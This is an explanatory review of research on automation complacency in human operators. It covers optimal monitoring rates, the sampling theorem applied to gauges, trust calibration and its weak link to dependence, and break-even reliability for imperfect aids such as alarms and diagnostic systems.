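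The chance in the rule is the probability that something is wrong while the automation is silent, which can be much lower than the proportion of faults the automation misses. Suppose a fault is present at 100 of the 1,000 moments when an operator could look, and an alarm sounds at 90 of those 100 and never sounds falsely. The alarm is silent at the other 910 moments, and a fault is present at 10 of them. The chance of a fault while the alarm is silent is therefore 10/910, or 1.1%, although the alarm misses 10% of faults.

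Without the alarm, the same operator would face a 10% chance of a fault at every moment and should always look. With the alarm, the operator should look only when it sounds, so detection of the faults it misses falls from 100% to zero. This is the largest drop that dependence can cause, and it happens even though the operator has made no mistake.

The rule gives another reason why slow and missed responses occur mainly under high workload. An operator with more to do loses more by interrupting that work to check the automation. If the loss per check rises from 1 point to 3, the break-even chance rises from 5% to 15%, and even the operator who faces a 12% chance should stop checking.

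This assumes, among other things, that a look always reveals the fault in time to prevent the whole loss. If looks reveal only half the faults, each look is worth half as much, and the break-even chance doubles to 10%.

The rule also assumes that the operator knows the chance of a failure, which is hard to learn when failures are rare. If each look has a 2% chance of finding a failure, an operator who looks 50 times has a 36% chance of finding none. An operator who never looks can't discover that the chance has risen from 2% to 12%. An occasional check therefore has some value as a test of the automation, even when the fault it might find wouldn't justify looking, and the simple rule leaves this value out.

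Someone also has to decide how bad a miss is compared with an interruption. If a miss loses 1,000 points instead of 20, checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a failure is above 0.1%. The argument is therefore a much weaker defence of a flight crew who rarely check an instrument that could warn them of a crash than of a student who neglects a gauge in a laboratory. In 1993, Parasuraman and colleagues told participants to focus on the other tasks but still supervise the automation. Those instructions don't determine how much tracking performance a participant should give up to catch one more fault, so they don't determine an optimal rate of checking.

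### How often should someone look at a gauge?

Moray's proposed standard comes from the sampling theorem, a result in communications engineering. If a signal contains no component faster than *W* cycles per second (its bandwidth), a person can reconstruct it completely from regular readings, provided that

*readings per second ≥ 2W*

A gauge whose fastest movement takes 20 seconds per cycle has a bandwidth of 0.05 cycles per second, so an observer would need to check it at twice that rate, or once every 10 seconds.

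*Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) describes the psychologist John Senders's experiments on whether people look at gauges in this way. In the first, five students watched four dials with randomly moving pointers for an hour a day over 30 days, pressing a key whenever a pointer crossed a threshold. A camera recorded samples of their eye movements. Their looks per second at each dial closely followed the line 0.05 + 2.44*W*, near the theoretical 2*W*. In later experiments, five high school students watched six dials, including two that moved very slowly. The relationship was again almost perfectly linear, but much flatter, at 0.18 + 0.61*W*.

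The two lines give these rates for the slowest and fastest dials:

| Dial | Looks per second required (2*W*) | Looks per second observed |
|---|---|---|
| Slowest of four | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Fastest of four | 1.28 | 1.61 |
| Slowest of six | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Fastest of six | 0.96 | 0.47 |

By the 2*W* standard, the students with six dials were sceptical about the slowest dial and complacent about the fastest, even though they had no automation to depend on. Senders suggested that the students kept returning to the slow dials because they forgot where the pointers had been, which left less time for the fast ones. A researcher who found the same shortfall in checking the fast dials in an experiment with automation could easily mistake it for overtrust.

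The standard also depends on what an observer can take in at a glance. If people can read a pointer's speed as well as its position, the theorem requires only *W* looks per second. The fastest of the six dials then needs 0.48 looks per second, which is almost exactly how often the students looked at it. They would be eutactic under this assumption, but complacent if they could read only the pointer's position.

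A further problem is that the students only had to notice when a pointer crossed a threshold, not reconstruct the whole signal. They could safely leave a pointer unchecked for longer when it was far from the threshold and moving slowly. *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers* (Senders, Elkind and colleagues, 1966) had already proposed that the time until the next look depends on the last reading, but the study's equipment could not record the eyes and the pointers together.

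Eisma and colleagues tracked the eyes of 86 students who watched six dials in seven 90-second videos. The probability of looking at a dial depended on its pointer's position and speed. The students also looked at the dials at closer to the theoretical rates when the fast dials were in the middle of the display than when they were at the edges. Part of what looks like too little sampling may therefore be a response to the effort of moving the eyes.

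Outside the laboratory, the frequency content of most signals is unknown. A valve may work for a year and then jam, and an operator could not use a bandwidth calculated from that year to decide how often to inspect it. Senders and colleagues acknowledged that most natural situations are hard to describe quantitatively, and advised analysts to take account of the limits of their simple theories.

The theorem also takes no account of how much a miss matters, but a model by Carbonell, summarised by Eisma and colleagues, does. Each instrument has a risk equal to the loss if its pointer exceeds a limit, multiplied by the probability that it will. That probability grows with the time since the operator last looked. The operator should always look at the instrument with the highest risk, which postpones looking at the others. This is close to the simple rule above, except that the loss from looking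 comes from the risks on the other instruments, and the model uses no fixed sampling rate. Carbonell and colleagues tested the model experimentally, but it has attracted little attention since.

Researchers can judge monitoring without using bandwidth in tasks where a specific set of readings would confirm or refute the aid's advice. Reichenbach and colleagues did this by measuring the share of those readings that students opened. Their standard is much easier to apply than Moray's, but under it every unopened reading counts as a shortfall, even if opening it would not have been worth the effort.

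### A model in which reliability makes no difference

In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) calculated an optimal way to monitor a flight simulation in which automation did one of several tasks. Their model scores how a person divides attention among the tasks, so researchers can compare a participant's score with the best possible one. They found the optimal strategy was the same however reliable the automation was.

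This is compatible with the simple rule that a more reliable aid makes checking less worthwhile, because the rule only determines whether to check, and checking can be worthwhile at every level of reliability in an experiment. In the 1993 design, for example, a fault that the automation missed stayed visible for 10 seconds, so anyone who looked at the meters every 10 seconds, or 60 times in a ten-minute block, could catch every one. About 12% of those looks would find a fault at low reliability, with seven missed faults per block, and about 3% would at high reliability, with two.

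| Loss from a miss | Low reliability | High reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 2.3 points gained per look: check | 0.7 points gained per look: don't check |
| 40 points | 4.7 points gained per look: check | 1.3 points gained per look: check |

Each look again loses the participant 1 point. If a miss loses 20 points, the participant should check only the less reliable automation. If it loses 40, the participant should look every 10 seconds at both levels of reliability. Looking more often would gain nothing, because this schedule already catches every fault. A time limit and a high enough penalty for misses can thus make the best strategy the same at both levels. A standard based on how fast the pointers move would also be the same at both levels, because the automation's reliability doesn't affect how they move.

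Bagheri and Jamieson then applied the model to earlier data on how people monitored this kind of automation. Participants whose automation had constant, high reliability monitored it in a more "expensive" way than the others. This is better evidence of poor monitoring than a low detection rate, because it measures how people divided their attention against a standard. But it doesn't show whether they looked too often or too rarely, since either can waste points.

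The same participants' monitoring became more efficient over time, which Bagheri and Jamieson considered inconsistent with complacency. If a long run of reliable operation makes people check less and less, their monitoring should get worse. The improvement looks more like people learning to divide their attention among unfamiliar tasks. But it is evidence only against the kind of complacency that builds up with experience. By Moray's definition, someone who starts far below the optimal monitoring rate and moves closer to it is still complacent until they reach it.

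### Missing a fault in plain view

Looking too rarely at the automated display can't be the whole reason operators miss failures. Duley and colleagues (1997) superimposed the display that the automation monitored on the tracking task, so participants who kept their eyes on the tracking target also had the gauges in view. They still missed the automation's failures.

The result resembles the "looking without seeing" that Reichenbach and colleagues found among their students. In both cases, an eye-tracker would have recorded adequate monitoring.

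Duley's result is a problem for Moray's standard if "sampling" means moving the eyes, but less of a problem if people also have to switch attention between things in the same place. Senders and colleagues thought they do, and distinguished overt sampling, which an observer can see, from covert sampling, which nobody can observe directly. On that view, participants with the superimposed display may have attended to the gauges only occasionally, perhaps at the optimal rate.

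This rescues the argument but makes it much harder to test. Researchers can test a claim about where people look by recording their eye movements. They have no comparable record of covert sampling, so they would have to infer it from the responses, including the misses. Moray and Inagaki said those data could not establish complacency, and they can't establish optimal monitoring either.

### When faults are rare

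People can miss far more targets when targets are rare, even without automation. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had participants search cluttered images for tools, much as airport staff search X-rays of luggage. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Some of this loss can be optimal too. When a reading is ambiguous, a sensible observer takes into account how common faults are, and demands stronger evidence for something that hardly ever happens. Suppose that readings vary at random and that the average reading during a fault is two standard deviations higher than normal. If a miss is as bad as a false report, the policy with the fewest errors detects the following shares of faults:

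| Readings that come from a fault | Faults detected by the best policy |
|---|---|
| 50% | 84% |
| 10% | 46% |
| 2% | 17% |

The person in this example looks at every reading, so sampling doesn't explain the misses. As before, the result depends on the relative losses from misses and false reports. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false report, the best policy detects 71% of the faults even when they make up only 2% of readings.

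An aid that leaves fewer faults to find can therefore increase the measured effect of dependence simply because faults are rarer. Suppose, using invented figures for the 1993 design, that people working by hand detect 80% of faults when there are 16 per block and 60% when there are two, and that people with the aid detect 45% of the two it misses. The usual comparison, 80% against 45%, shows a drop of 35 percentage points. Of these, 20 would occur in anyone who met so few faults, and only 15 are specific to having the aid.

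Which figure to use depends on the purpose. Someone deciding whether to install the aid should count all 35 points, because the aid is why the operator rarely encounters a fault. A researcher who wants to show that the operator relied too much on the aid to do the checking can count only the 15.

Rarity is unlikely to explain the 1993 results by itself, because participants with no other task detected nearly every fault. It probably mattered mainly when participants had other tasks, because people who seldom find anything when they look have good reason to spend their time on tasks that always need attention.

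### Does "complacency" explain anything?

The term "complacency" had critics long before Moray and Inagaki. In 1981, at an aviation safety seminar, the psychologist Earl Wiener gave a talk titled "Complacency: is the term useful for air safety?" Moray and Inagaki objected partly on moral grounds. They wrote that calling an operator complacent blames the operator, when the behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design". Aerossurance, an aviation consultancy, quotes that passage in its article *Complacency* to question the term.

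Under the decision rule, a design change can alter whether an operator should check. If a failure has a 2% chance of occurring and missing it loses 20 points, not checking loses 0.4 points on average. The operator is therefore right not to check when each look takes 1 point off the score. If a designer moves the gauge so that a look takes off only 0.3 points, the operator should check every time. Misses would then fall without any change in the operator's character.

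Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel made a more general criticism in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004). They argued that complacency and similar terms replace one label with another without identifying a mechanism, and are defined too loosely for any evidence to refute them. An investigator may say that a crew missed a warning because they were complacent, then cite the missed warning as evidence of complacency.

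Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (2008) that a large body of experiments supports the concepts in their title. They argued that researchers can measure these concepts through behaviour, physiology and questionnaires, and can distinguish them from performance. If so, a claim about an operator's trust or workload can turn out to be false, and isn't merely another name for a poor result.

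Researchers can test whether complacency explains missed failures if they measure checking separately from misses. If people with automation look at the raw data less, and those who look least miss the most failures, then reduced checking is a real explanation for the misses. This still doesn't meet Moray and Inagaki's objection, because people who check less than they would by hand may still be checking as much as they should. Answering that objection requires a standard of optimal monitoring, which few experiments have.

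Computer modelling supports the existence of the complacency effect but does not support blaming operators for it. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a connectionist simulation, in which networks of simple units learn by adjusting their connections. It accounts for the basic complacency effect and the effects of varying reliability, task complexity and periodically returning control to the operator. Since a network that cannot feel self-satisfied can evidently produce the pattern, the pattern alone is no reason to attribute self-satisfaction to people.

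Definitions of complacency remain inconsistent. Gouraud and colleagues follow Moray and Inagaki in defining it as a non-optimal way of sampling information, based on overtrust, but a few lines later they say it can be seen as a strategy for optimising overall output across several tasks. Both may be true if the strategy aims for the best result and falls short, but a reader can't tell from the word "complacency" which sense an author means.

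In a 2012 paper discussed by Aerossurance, safety consultant Gemma Innes-Jones proposed replacing the term "complacency" with the questions of whether people perceived the risk and, if so, whether they were willing to tolerate it. The UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch considered her approach when it examined incidents in which trains had struck or nearly struck track workers. "Complacency and over familiarity" was the most common factor in its classification of incidents going back to 2005, appearing in 75% of them.

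In 2015, a team near Doncaster walked back along the line safely while trains were running. After lunch they assumed that they could safely do it again, and had a near miss. One safe walk is very weak evidence that the next will be safe. Even if one walk in 20 ended in a near miss, the first would go well 95% of the time. The whole team later agreed that complacency was a factor. If they misjudged the danger, training in risk perception might help. If they understood it but thought that stopping the trains was too much trouble, making it easier to stop them would probably help more.

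## What do the costs show about trust calibration?

A dependence cost alone is weak evidence of whether an operator's trust is well calibrated. Suppose an alarm catches 99% of faults, and one operator ignores it and watches the gauges as closely as someone without an alarm. This operator has no dependence cost when the alarm misses a fault, but almost certainly trusts the alarm too little. Another operator trusts the alarm as much as it deserves and looks at the gauges less often. This second operator is slow to notice the one fault in a hundred that the alarm misses, and so has a higher dependence cost despite having better calibrated trust.

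### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See describe several ways trust can fail to match an automated system's capability. Calibration, in their narrow sense, is whether the level of trust matches that capability. Resolution is how much trust changes when the capability changes. An invented example shows why researchers need to know both. Four operators each use three aids, which are right 60%, 75% and 90% of the time, and estimate how often each aid is right.

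| Operator | Estimate for the 60% aid | Estimate for the 75% aid | Estimate for the 90% aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 75% | 90% |
| B | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| C | 70% | 75% | 80% |
| D | 70% | 85% | 100% |

Operator A is right about every aid. B rates them all the same, so trusts the worst aid too much and the best one too little. C's estimates move in the right direction but only a third as far as they should, since (80 − 70)/(90 − 60) = 0.33. D judges the differences between aids correctly but overrates each one by 10 points.

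A researcher who tested only the 75% aid would conclude that A, B and C were equally well calibrated. Averaging over all three aids wouldn't reveal B's or C's miscalibration either, because their errors cancel out. To tell these operators apart, researchers have to vary the automation's reliability and measure trust at each level. To find out whether people act on their trust, they also have to measure dependence at each level.

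Estimates in per cent are easy to compare with an aid's reliability, but Lee and See would call them beliefs rather than trust. They treat trust as an attitude, using Ajzen and Fishbein's framework, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator may correctly believe that an aid is right 90% of the time and still feel uneasy about it. Questionnaires can measure this unease, but no rating corresponds to a particular reliability, so they are much better at measuring resolution than at showing whether the level of trust is right.

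Lee and See also ask how specific trust is. When trust has high functional specificity, operators trust each function of the automation according to how well that function works. For example, the operator of an alarm prone to false alarms should trust its silence but doubt its alerts.

Trust has high temporal specificity when it follows changes in capability over time. In the 1993 experiments, some participants used automation whose reliability changed every ten minutes, so well-calibrated trust would have risen and fallen with it. In the 2025 air traffic experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, the aid's reliability stayed the same, so a rise in a student's trust did not reflect any improvement in the aid.

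### How trust changes from one trial to the next

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured trust after every trial, whereas most researchers measure it once, at the end of an experiment. They showed 75 people a series of pictures and later asked them 40 times which of two pictures they had seen before. Each time, participants answered, received a recommendation from an aid, gave a final answer and learned whether it was correct. They then rated their trust in the aid on a scale that the researchers converted to 0–100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

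Wrong recommendations lowered trust more than right ones raised it. The size of the change also depended on the participant's own answers. The same kind of error by the aid lowered trust more when the participant's final answer was also wrong. A right recommendation raised trust more when the participant's first answer had been wrong.

Trust can fall after an error without showing high temporal specificity. An aid that is always 80% reliable will be wrong on about one trial in five, and an operator who knows this learns almost nothing from the next error. Early on, when the operator doesn't yet know how reliable the aid is, an error is evidence and should lower trust. To separate useful adjustment from overreaction, researchers would have to change the aid's reliability during the session and see whether trust settles at a new level.

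The results also make it risky to measure trust only after a failure. Suppose two operators trust an alarm equally until it misses a fault, and only one of them catches the fault. If the other operator finds out, the bad outcome will probably lower their trust more than the first operator's. A researcher who then compared trust with performance would find that the operator with less trust had missed the fault, and might conclude that distrust caused the miss. Asking operators to rate their trust before the failure avoids this problem, though frequent ratings may make them think about the aid's errors more than they would at work.

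Failures can change behaviour as well as trust. Reichenbach and colleagues found that failures of the aid affected both trust and complacency more than correct advice did.

### Do people who trust automation more depend on it more?

In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed experiments that measured both. The average correlation across people was quite low, so people who trusted automation more did not necessarily depend on it more. In experiments that varied the automation's reliability, trust ratings rose with it about twice as fast as dependence did.

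Patton's 2023 dissertation includes an earlier review of the same question and gives the individual correlations. The review covers 14 articles on trust and dependence in general, and reports an average correlation of 0.15 in the results but 0.13 in the discussion. A correlation of 0.15 means differences in trust account for about 2% of the variation in dependence (0.15² = 0.02). The correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, but the highest came from an experiment with only six people.

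The average isn't very precise. Patton describes it as weighted, but 0.15 equals the unweighted average of the 25 listed correlations. Weighting them by the number of people gives about 0.16. Five of the 25 come from one article by Chien and colleagues, which supplies half of the total weight and probably counts some people more than once. Without that article, the weighted average falls to 0.10. All these averages are small, so the conclusion still holds.

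Measurement error makes the relationship look weaker than it is, because neither a questionnaire nor a short sample of behaviour captures a person's usual trust or dependence exactly. Suppose that two measurements of the same person's trust would correlate at 0.8 and two measurements of dependence at 0.5. The underlying correlation would then be

*0.15 / √(0.8 × 0.5) = 0.24*

Even then, trust would account for only about 6% of the variation. A slow response is even harder to defend as a measure of trust, because it is only an indirect sign of dependence, and dependence is a poor sign of trust.

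A low correlation across people doesn't mean that trust is badly calibrated. In most experiments, everyone in a group uses an equally reliable aid. If everyone were perfectly calibrated, they would all trust it equally, so trust couldn't correlate with anything across the group. Differences in reported trust may come partly from how people use rating scales, since one person's 5 may be another's 6.

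Trust and dependence can also both rise as automation becomes more reliable, even when they are unrelated across people. Patton found that both usually rose with reliability in the six articles that had varied it, although the articles contained too few figures to calculate a correlation. A group's average trust may therefore be a reasonable guide to how its members will respond to a better aid, but one member's rating is a poor guide to how much that person will depend on it.

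### Why trust should rise faster than dependence

The right amount of dependence on an aid needn't increase in step with its reliability, so the difference in speed that Patton and Wickens found doesn't show that people came to trust a better aid but failed to act on that trust as they should have.

Suppose an operator choosing between two answers is right 55% of the time without help. An aid that is right 60% of the time is more accurate, so an operator who can't tell when it is wrong does best by following it every time. The same is true of an aid that is right 90% of the time. Well-calibrated trust would be 30 points higher for the second aid, but the right amount of dependence would be 100% for both.

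Some people instead follow an aid about as often as it is right, which psychologists call probability matching. This looks like calibration but wastes much of the aid's value. If an aid is right 80% of the time and an operator follows it on a random 80% of trials, the operator will be right on

*0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%*

of them. The second term covers the trials on which the operator rejects the aid and it happens to be wrong. Following the aid every time would give 80%. According to Patton, people more often depend on automation even less than matching would predict, because they underestimate its reliability.

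The two-to-one ratio also depends on how researchers convert trust ratings into the same units as dependence. A change from 4 to 5 on a seven-point scale is a sixth of the scale's range, but nobody has shown that it is equivalent to a sixth of the range of dependence. The finding is good evidence that trust and dependence don't track each other exactly, but it doesn't show which is closer to the level it should be.

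Patton argues that "trust calibration" deserves less attention than it gets if researchers care about it only as a stand-in for dependence. Trust still affects what the work is like. An operator who has to depend on a system they distrust may feel more stress and watch it more closely, leaving less attention for other tasks.

### Seventeen army aviators

Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, measured trust and behaviour in the US Army experiment with 17 aviators. The aviators did four tasks at once in a flight simulation, in four trials of about five minutes each. They could switch on automation for any task, and when their performance dropped, a prompt suggested that they do so. The automation was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two. Before the trials, the aviators filled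 in a questionnaire about their general tendency to trust automation, and after each trial they filled in one about their trust in this automation.

Neither questionnaire predicted how long the aviators kept the automation on (p > 0.48), how often they switched it on unprompted, or how often they followed a prompt. Workload did predict whether they followed a prompt, with ratings averaging 20.8 when they did and 15.9 when they didn't. Busy aviators apparently accepted help because they needed it, whatever they thought of the automation.

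The sample was too small to establish that trust made no difference. Even if the correlation among 17 people is exactly zero, the 95% confidence interval for the true correlation runs from −0.48 to 0.48. A very strong relationship is therefore unlikely, but the average correlation of 0.15 from Patton's review is well within the interval. An experiment with 17 people would detect a true correlation of 0.15 only about one time in eleven, and detecting it four times out of five would require about 350 people.

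Each aviator completed the second questionnaire four times, which helps a little. But even if all 68 answers were independent, which they aren't, the interval would run from −0.24 to 0.24. The experiment is consistent with the larger body of evidence that trust is a weak predictor of use, but it doesn't prove that aviators' trust is irrelevant.

The aviators also used the automation about as much when it was 70% reliable as when it was 90% reliable. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators may have considered both levels good enough. That could have been sensible, since a 10% increase in automation use was associated with a task score about one point higher. The aviators may also have failed to notice the difference, because they had only a few minutes with each version. Ranes and colleagues don't report testing whether trust ratings differed between the two levels, the comparison that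 would show resolution.

### Trust and monitoring

Patton's review suggests that how little people monitor automation may be the best behavioural measure of their trust in it, better than how much they use it. The average correlation between trust and monitoring was −0.14, or −0.31 without a study in which people had to request extra information rather than glance at it. But the −0.31 comes from only 41 people, and two of its three correlations come from the same 35.

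Patton describes two experiments in which people looked at the automated task less as their workload increased. Their trust stayed the same in one experiment and fell in the other. If busy people look away from automation they have begun to distrust, a researcher can't use their eye movements to measure trust without knowing how busy they are.

Two experiments in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) seem to show the link between trust and poor monitoring more clearly. Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. As the system became more reliable, they trusted it more and monitored it less well. Their monitoring also got worse with experience and was poorer when the displays were more complex. In a dissertation with the same design, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential,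 and Task Complexity*, Bailey (2004) reports that participants with higher trust monitored worse overall when the two experiments were combined.

A correlation of this kind can appear even if trust has no effect on monitoring. Suppose people with an 80% reliable system rate their trust at about 5 out of 10 and detect 70% of its failures, while people with a 98% reliable system rate it at about 8 and detect 40%. Suppose also that within each group, those who trust the system more detect as many failures as the rest. A researcher who combined the groups would still find that higher trust went with poorer detection, because reliability affects both. Combining two experiments can produce the same misleading correlation if trust and the difficulty of monitoring both differ between them.

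Higher reliability could also impair detection independently of trust, because it makes failures rarer. A relationship between trust and detection among people who use equally reliable systems and face the same number of failures would be much stronger evidence that trust matters. Such a study would also need a manual baseline, since Bailey and Scerbo's more complex displays would be harder to monitor with or without automation. Even then, showing that people trusted the system too much would require a standard for optimal monitoring.

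### Questionnaires about complacency

If some people are generally prone to complacency, researchers might be able to identify them with a questionnaire before they use the automation. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman developed the best-known one, the Complacency Potential Rating Scale, in 1993. Respondents report their attitudes to familiar technology, such as whether they feel safer depositing money at a cash machine than with a teller.

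The results conflict. Lee and See cite an experiment by the same researchers in which people worked with automation of constant reliability. Those who scored high on complacency potential detected 53.4% of its failures, while those who scored low detected 18.7%, the opposite of what the scale's name suggests. Lee and See note that highly trusting people tend to judge other people's trustworthiness better. They suggest, as a possibility to investigate, that such people may also adjust their trust in automation better.

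MITRE (2021) describes a study of 40 students with the more expected result, in which students with high scores did worse at monitoring an automated system. But they also did worse at tracking, which they did by hand. If they had neglected the monitoring because they left it to the automation, they should have had more attention for tracking. Scores also correlated strongly with measures of proneness to boredom (0.60) and everyday lapses of attention (0.71). The high scorers may have been more easily distracted, whatever they thought about automation.

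*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an attempt to improve the questionnaire. The older scale is mainly about trust in particular machines, so the researchers wrote ten new items about using and monitoring automation during busy work. Among 475 online participants, the items formed two groups, one about using automation to reduce workload and one about monitoring it. Only the monitoring items were related to how often people said they would check automation in imagined situations, with a correlation of magnitude 0.42.

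That is a moderate relationship, but both measures are self-reports from the same survey. Someone who says that close monitoring is a waste of time will probably also say that they wouldn't do much of it. Researchers would need to observe the same people working with automation to find out whether their answers predict their behavior. A general questionnaire also can't measure calibration by itself, because people answer it without reference to any particular system's capability.

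### Comparing what people check with what they need to check

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) measured complacency more directly. They had 24 people run a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. For each diagnosis, they could compare the information participants looked at with the information needed to verify it:

*Verification = necessary readings opened / all readings needed to test the advice*

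Suppose an aid diagnoses a leaking valve, and an operator needs three readings to confirm or rule this out. One operator opens six readings, including only two of the three needed, and scores 67%. Another opens only the three needed and scores 100%. Counting clicks or measuring time would make the first operator look more careful.

Unlike a detection rate, this measure doesn't require the automation to fail. Each correct diagnosis by the aid gives the researcher another observation, so one participant can provide dozens without learning to distrust it. That largely solves the problem of estimating people's behaviour from a single first failure.

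Bahner and colleagues found that participants did not check the aid's advice enough. High complacency, measured this way, was associated with following a wrong recommendation, though not everyone who checked too little followed one.

Some of the students Manzey and colleagues tested opened every necessary reading and still followed a wrong diagnosis, so a high score for opening readings shows only that an operator had the evidence on the screen.

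The measure suits diagnosis better than continuous monitoring, because researchers can list the readings that would test a specific diagnosis. When an alarm is silent, there is no particular fault to test for, so the operator would have to keep checking everything indefinitely. Participants also had to open the readings to see them, which made checks easy to record but took more effort than glancing at a gauge. People might check more often if the readings were always visible.

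Since full checking isn't always worth the effort, a low verification score doesn't prove that an operator depends on the aid too much. Verification scores don't measure trust either, because an operator who is sure the aid is right may still check everything if the instructions require it.

Researchers could still use verification to study calibration by varying the aid's reliability. If people open 95% of the necessary readings when the aid is right 70% of the time, but only 60% when it is right 95% of the time, their dependence evidently responds to its reliability. If they open 80% in both cases, they either haven't noticed the difference or don't act on it. Trust ratings taken at the same two reliability levels would help show which.

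The other measures also become more informative when researchers vary reliability, keep workload and the number of faults the same, and ask about trust before the automation fails.

| Measure | What it can show about calibration | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Detection of faults that the automation misses | Whether people miss more as reliability rises, beyond what unaided people miss when faults are equally rare | Whether they trusted the automation, were busy, or looked at the fault without recognising it |
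| Response time | Whether people respond later to missed faults as reliability rises, or sooner to alerts as false alarms become rarer | Whether a delay came from not looking, a hard diagnosis or careful checking |
| Gaze | Whether people look at the raw data less when the automation is more reliable | Whether they took in what they saw, or looked away because of other work |
| Verification | Whether people check more of the necessary information when advice is less reliable | Whether full checking is worth the effort, or whether they understood what they opened |
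| Trust rating | Whether trust rises with reliability and, with separate questions, differs between functions | Which rating a given reliability deserves, or whether people will act on their trust |

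## When do the costs outweigh the benefits?

An aid can be worth having even if it makes its operator slower or less accurate every time it fails, because it also helps every time it works. Its overall value depends on how large the gains and losses are and how often each occurs.

### The break-even reliability

Suppose an aid improves performance by *B* when it is right and worsens it by *C* when it fails, both measured against unaided work. *C* is the dependence cost. If the aid is right on a proportion *r* of occasions, the average gain is

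*rB − (1 − r)C*

which is positive when

*r > C / (B + C)*

If a correct alarm saves 5 seconds and a failure adds 15, the break-even reliability is 15 / (5 + 15) = 75%. An alarm that is right 90% of the time would save 3 seconds on average, and one that is right 60% of the time would lose 3 seconds.

The same aid can have a different break-even point for each measure. In the invented example of an operator watching a pressure gauge, *B* is 5 seconds and *C* is 6 for response time, so the alarm improves the average if it announces more than 55% of faults. For detection, *B* is 10 percentage points and *C* is 30, so the alarm must announce more than 75% of faults to help. An alarm that announced 70% would make this operator faster on average but worse at detecting faults.

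An average in seconds also doesn't account for rare catastrophes. If a late response occasionally destroys an aircraft, *C* should include that loss, multiplied by how much more often it happens with the aid than without it. A laboratory experiment can't measure this. If *C* were 10,000 times *B*, the aid would have to be right about 99.99% of the time to break even.

The formula omits effects on other tasks too. If an aid frees attention that is worth *G* on every occasion, whether or not the aid is right, the condition becomes

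*r > (C − G) / (B + C)*

If *G* is 3 seconds, the break-even point in the first example falls from 75% to 60%. People do seem to make this exchange. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) reports that participants accepted less accurate threat detection so that they could give more attention to a tracking task. But *G* can be negative, as it was for the students in the joystick experiment whose tracking got worse when their aid raised many false alarms.

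*B* and *C* can also change with reliability, because people may check a more reliable aid less. Suppose that raising an alarm's reliability from 90% to 98% raises the loss per failure from 15 seconds to 60. The break-even point rises from 75% to 92%, but the average saving still grows from 3.0 seconds to 3.7. Values of *B* and *C* measured with one aid may therefore be wrong for a more reliable one.

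### Where does the figure of 70% come from?

Wickens and Dixon (2007) looked for the break-even point in published experiments. *Separation Management*, a report by Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes their method. Wickens and Dixon collected 35 comparisons between people with an imperfect aid and people with none, from 16 studies. They scored a comparison as +1 if performance was significantly better with the aid, −1 if it was significantly worse, and 0 otherwise. A few comparisons scored +2 or −2 because an aid differed significantly from another aid that itself differed from manual work. They then fitted a straight line relating the scores to the aids' reliability. The line crossed zero at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

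A weakness of this scoring is that statistical significance depends on the number of participants. The same benefit might score +1 in an experiment with 100 people and 0 in one with ten. Rein and colleagues instead used Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation. They also dropped several studies, including the 1993 experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues, because the unaided conditions weren't comparable enough with the aided ones. With 34 comparisons from 12 studies, the best-fitting line was

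*d = 7.11r − 4.64*

which crosses zero at 65%. That looks like good agreement with Wickens and Dixon, but nine of the 12 studies were also in the earlier analysis, so it isn't an independent confirmation. The estimate is also very imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 39% to 72%, and reliability accounted for only 24% of the variation in the effects.

In the FAA analysis, people did worse with an aid than without one in only two of the 12 studies, and both came from the same research group and used similar tasks. Rein and colleagues point out that without those two studies, there would be no crossover to estimate.

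### Why there is no universal threshold

If 65% or 70% were a general threshold, aids near or below it should all be of little use or harmful. The FAA analysis includes five groups of results for aids that were 60–67% reliable, with a positive *d* meaning that people did better with the aid:

| Task | Reliability | Effect of the aid (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Visual search | 67% | +2.89 and +3.23 |
| Air traffic control, certified controllers | 67% | +0.07 |
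| Simulated drone flights | 64% | −0.42 to −0.78 |
| Joystick and gauge, miss-prone aid | 60% | −1.01 and +0.37 |
| Joystick and gauge, false-alarm-prone aid | 60% | −2.23 and −2.37 |

By convention, a *d* of 0.8 is large, so these aids ranged from very helpful to very harmful. The aids in the last two rows come from the same experiment and are equally reliable, which suggests that the type of error matters as well as the number.

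Much of the remaining difference may come from workload. In 19 of the 34 comparisons, the aided task was the only one people had to do, and all 19 favoured the aid. In the other 15 comparisons, people had several tasks, and nine of these comparisons went against the aid. A busy operator can check a doubtful alert only by neglecting something else. In the simulated drone flights of 2005, unreliable alarms helped pilots only under light load. The pattern across studies is weaker evidence, because all nine unfavourable results come from two studies.

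The break-even point also depends on how well people do alone. Suppose an operator follows the aid every time and is right on a proportion *m* of occasions without it. When the aid is right, the operator gains 1 − *m*, and when it is wrong, the operator loses *m*. The break-even reliability is then

*m / (1 − m + m) = m*

or simply the operator's own accuracy. An aid that is right 67% of the time would help someone who finds half the targets alone and hurt someone who finds 90%, if both always followed it.

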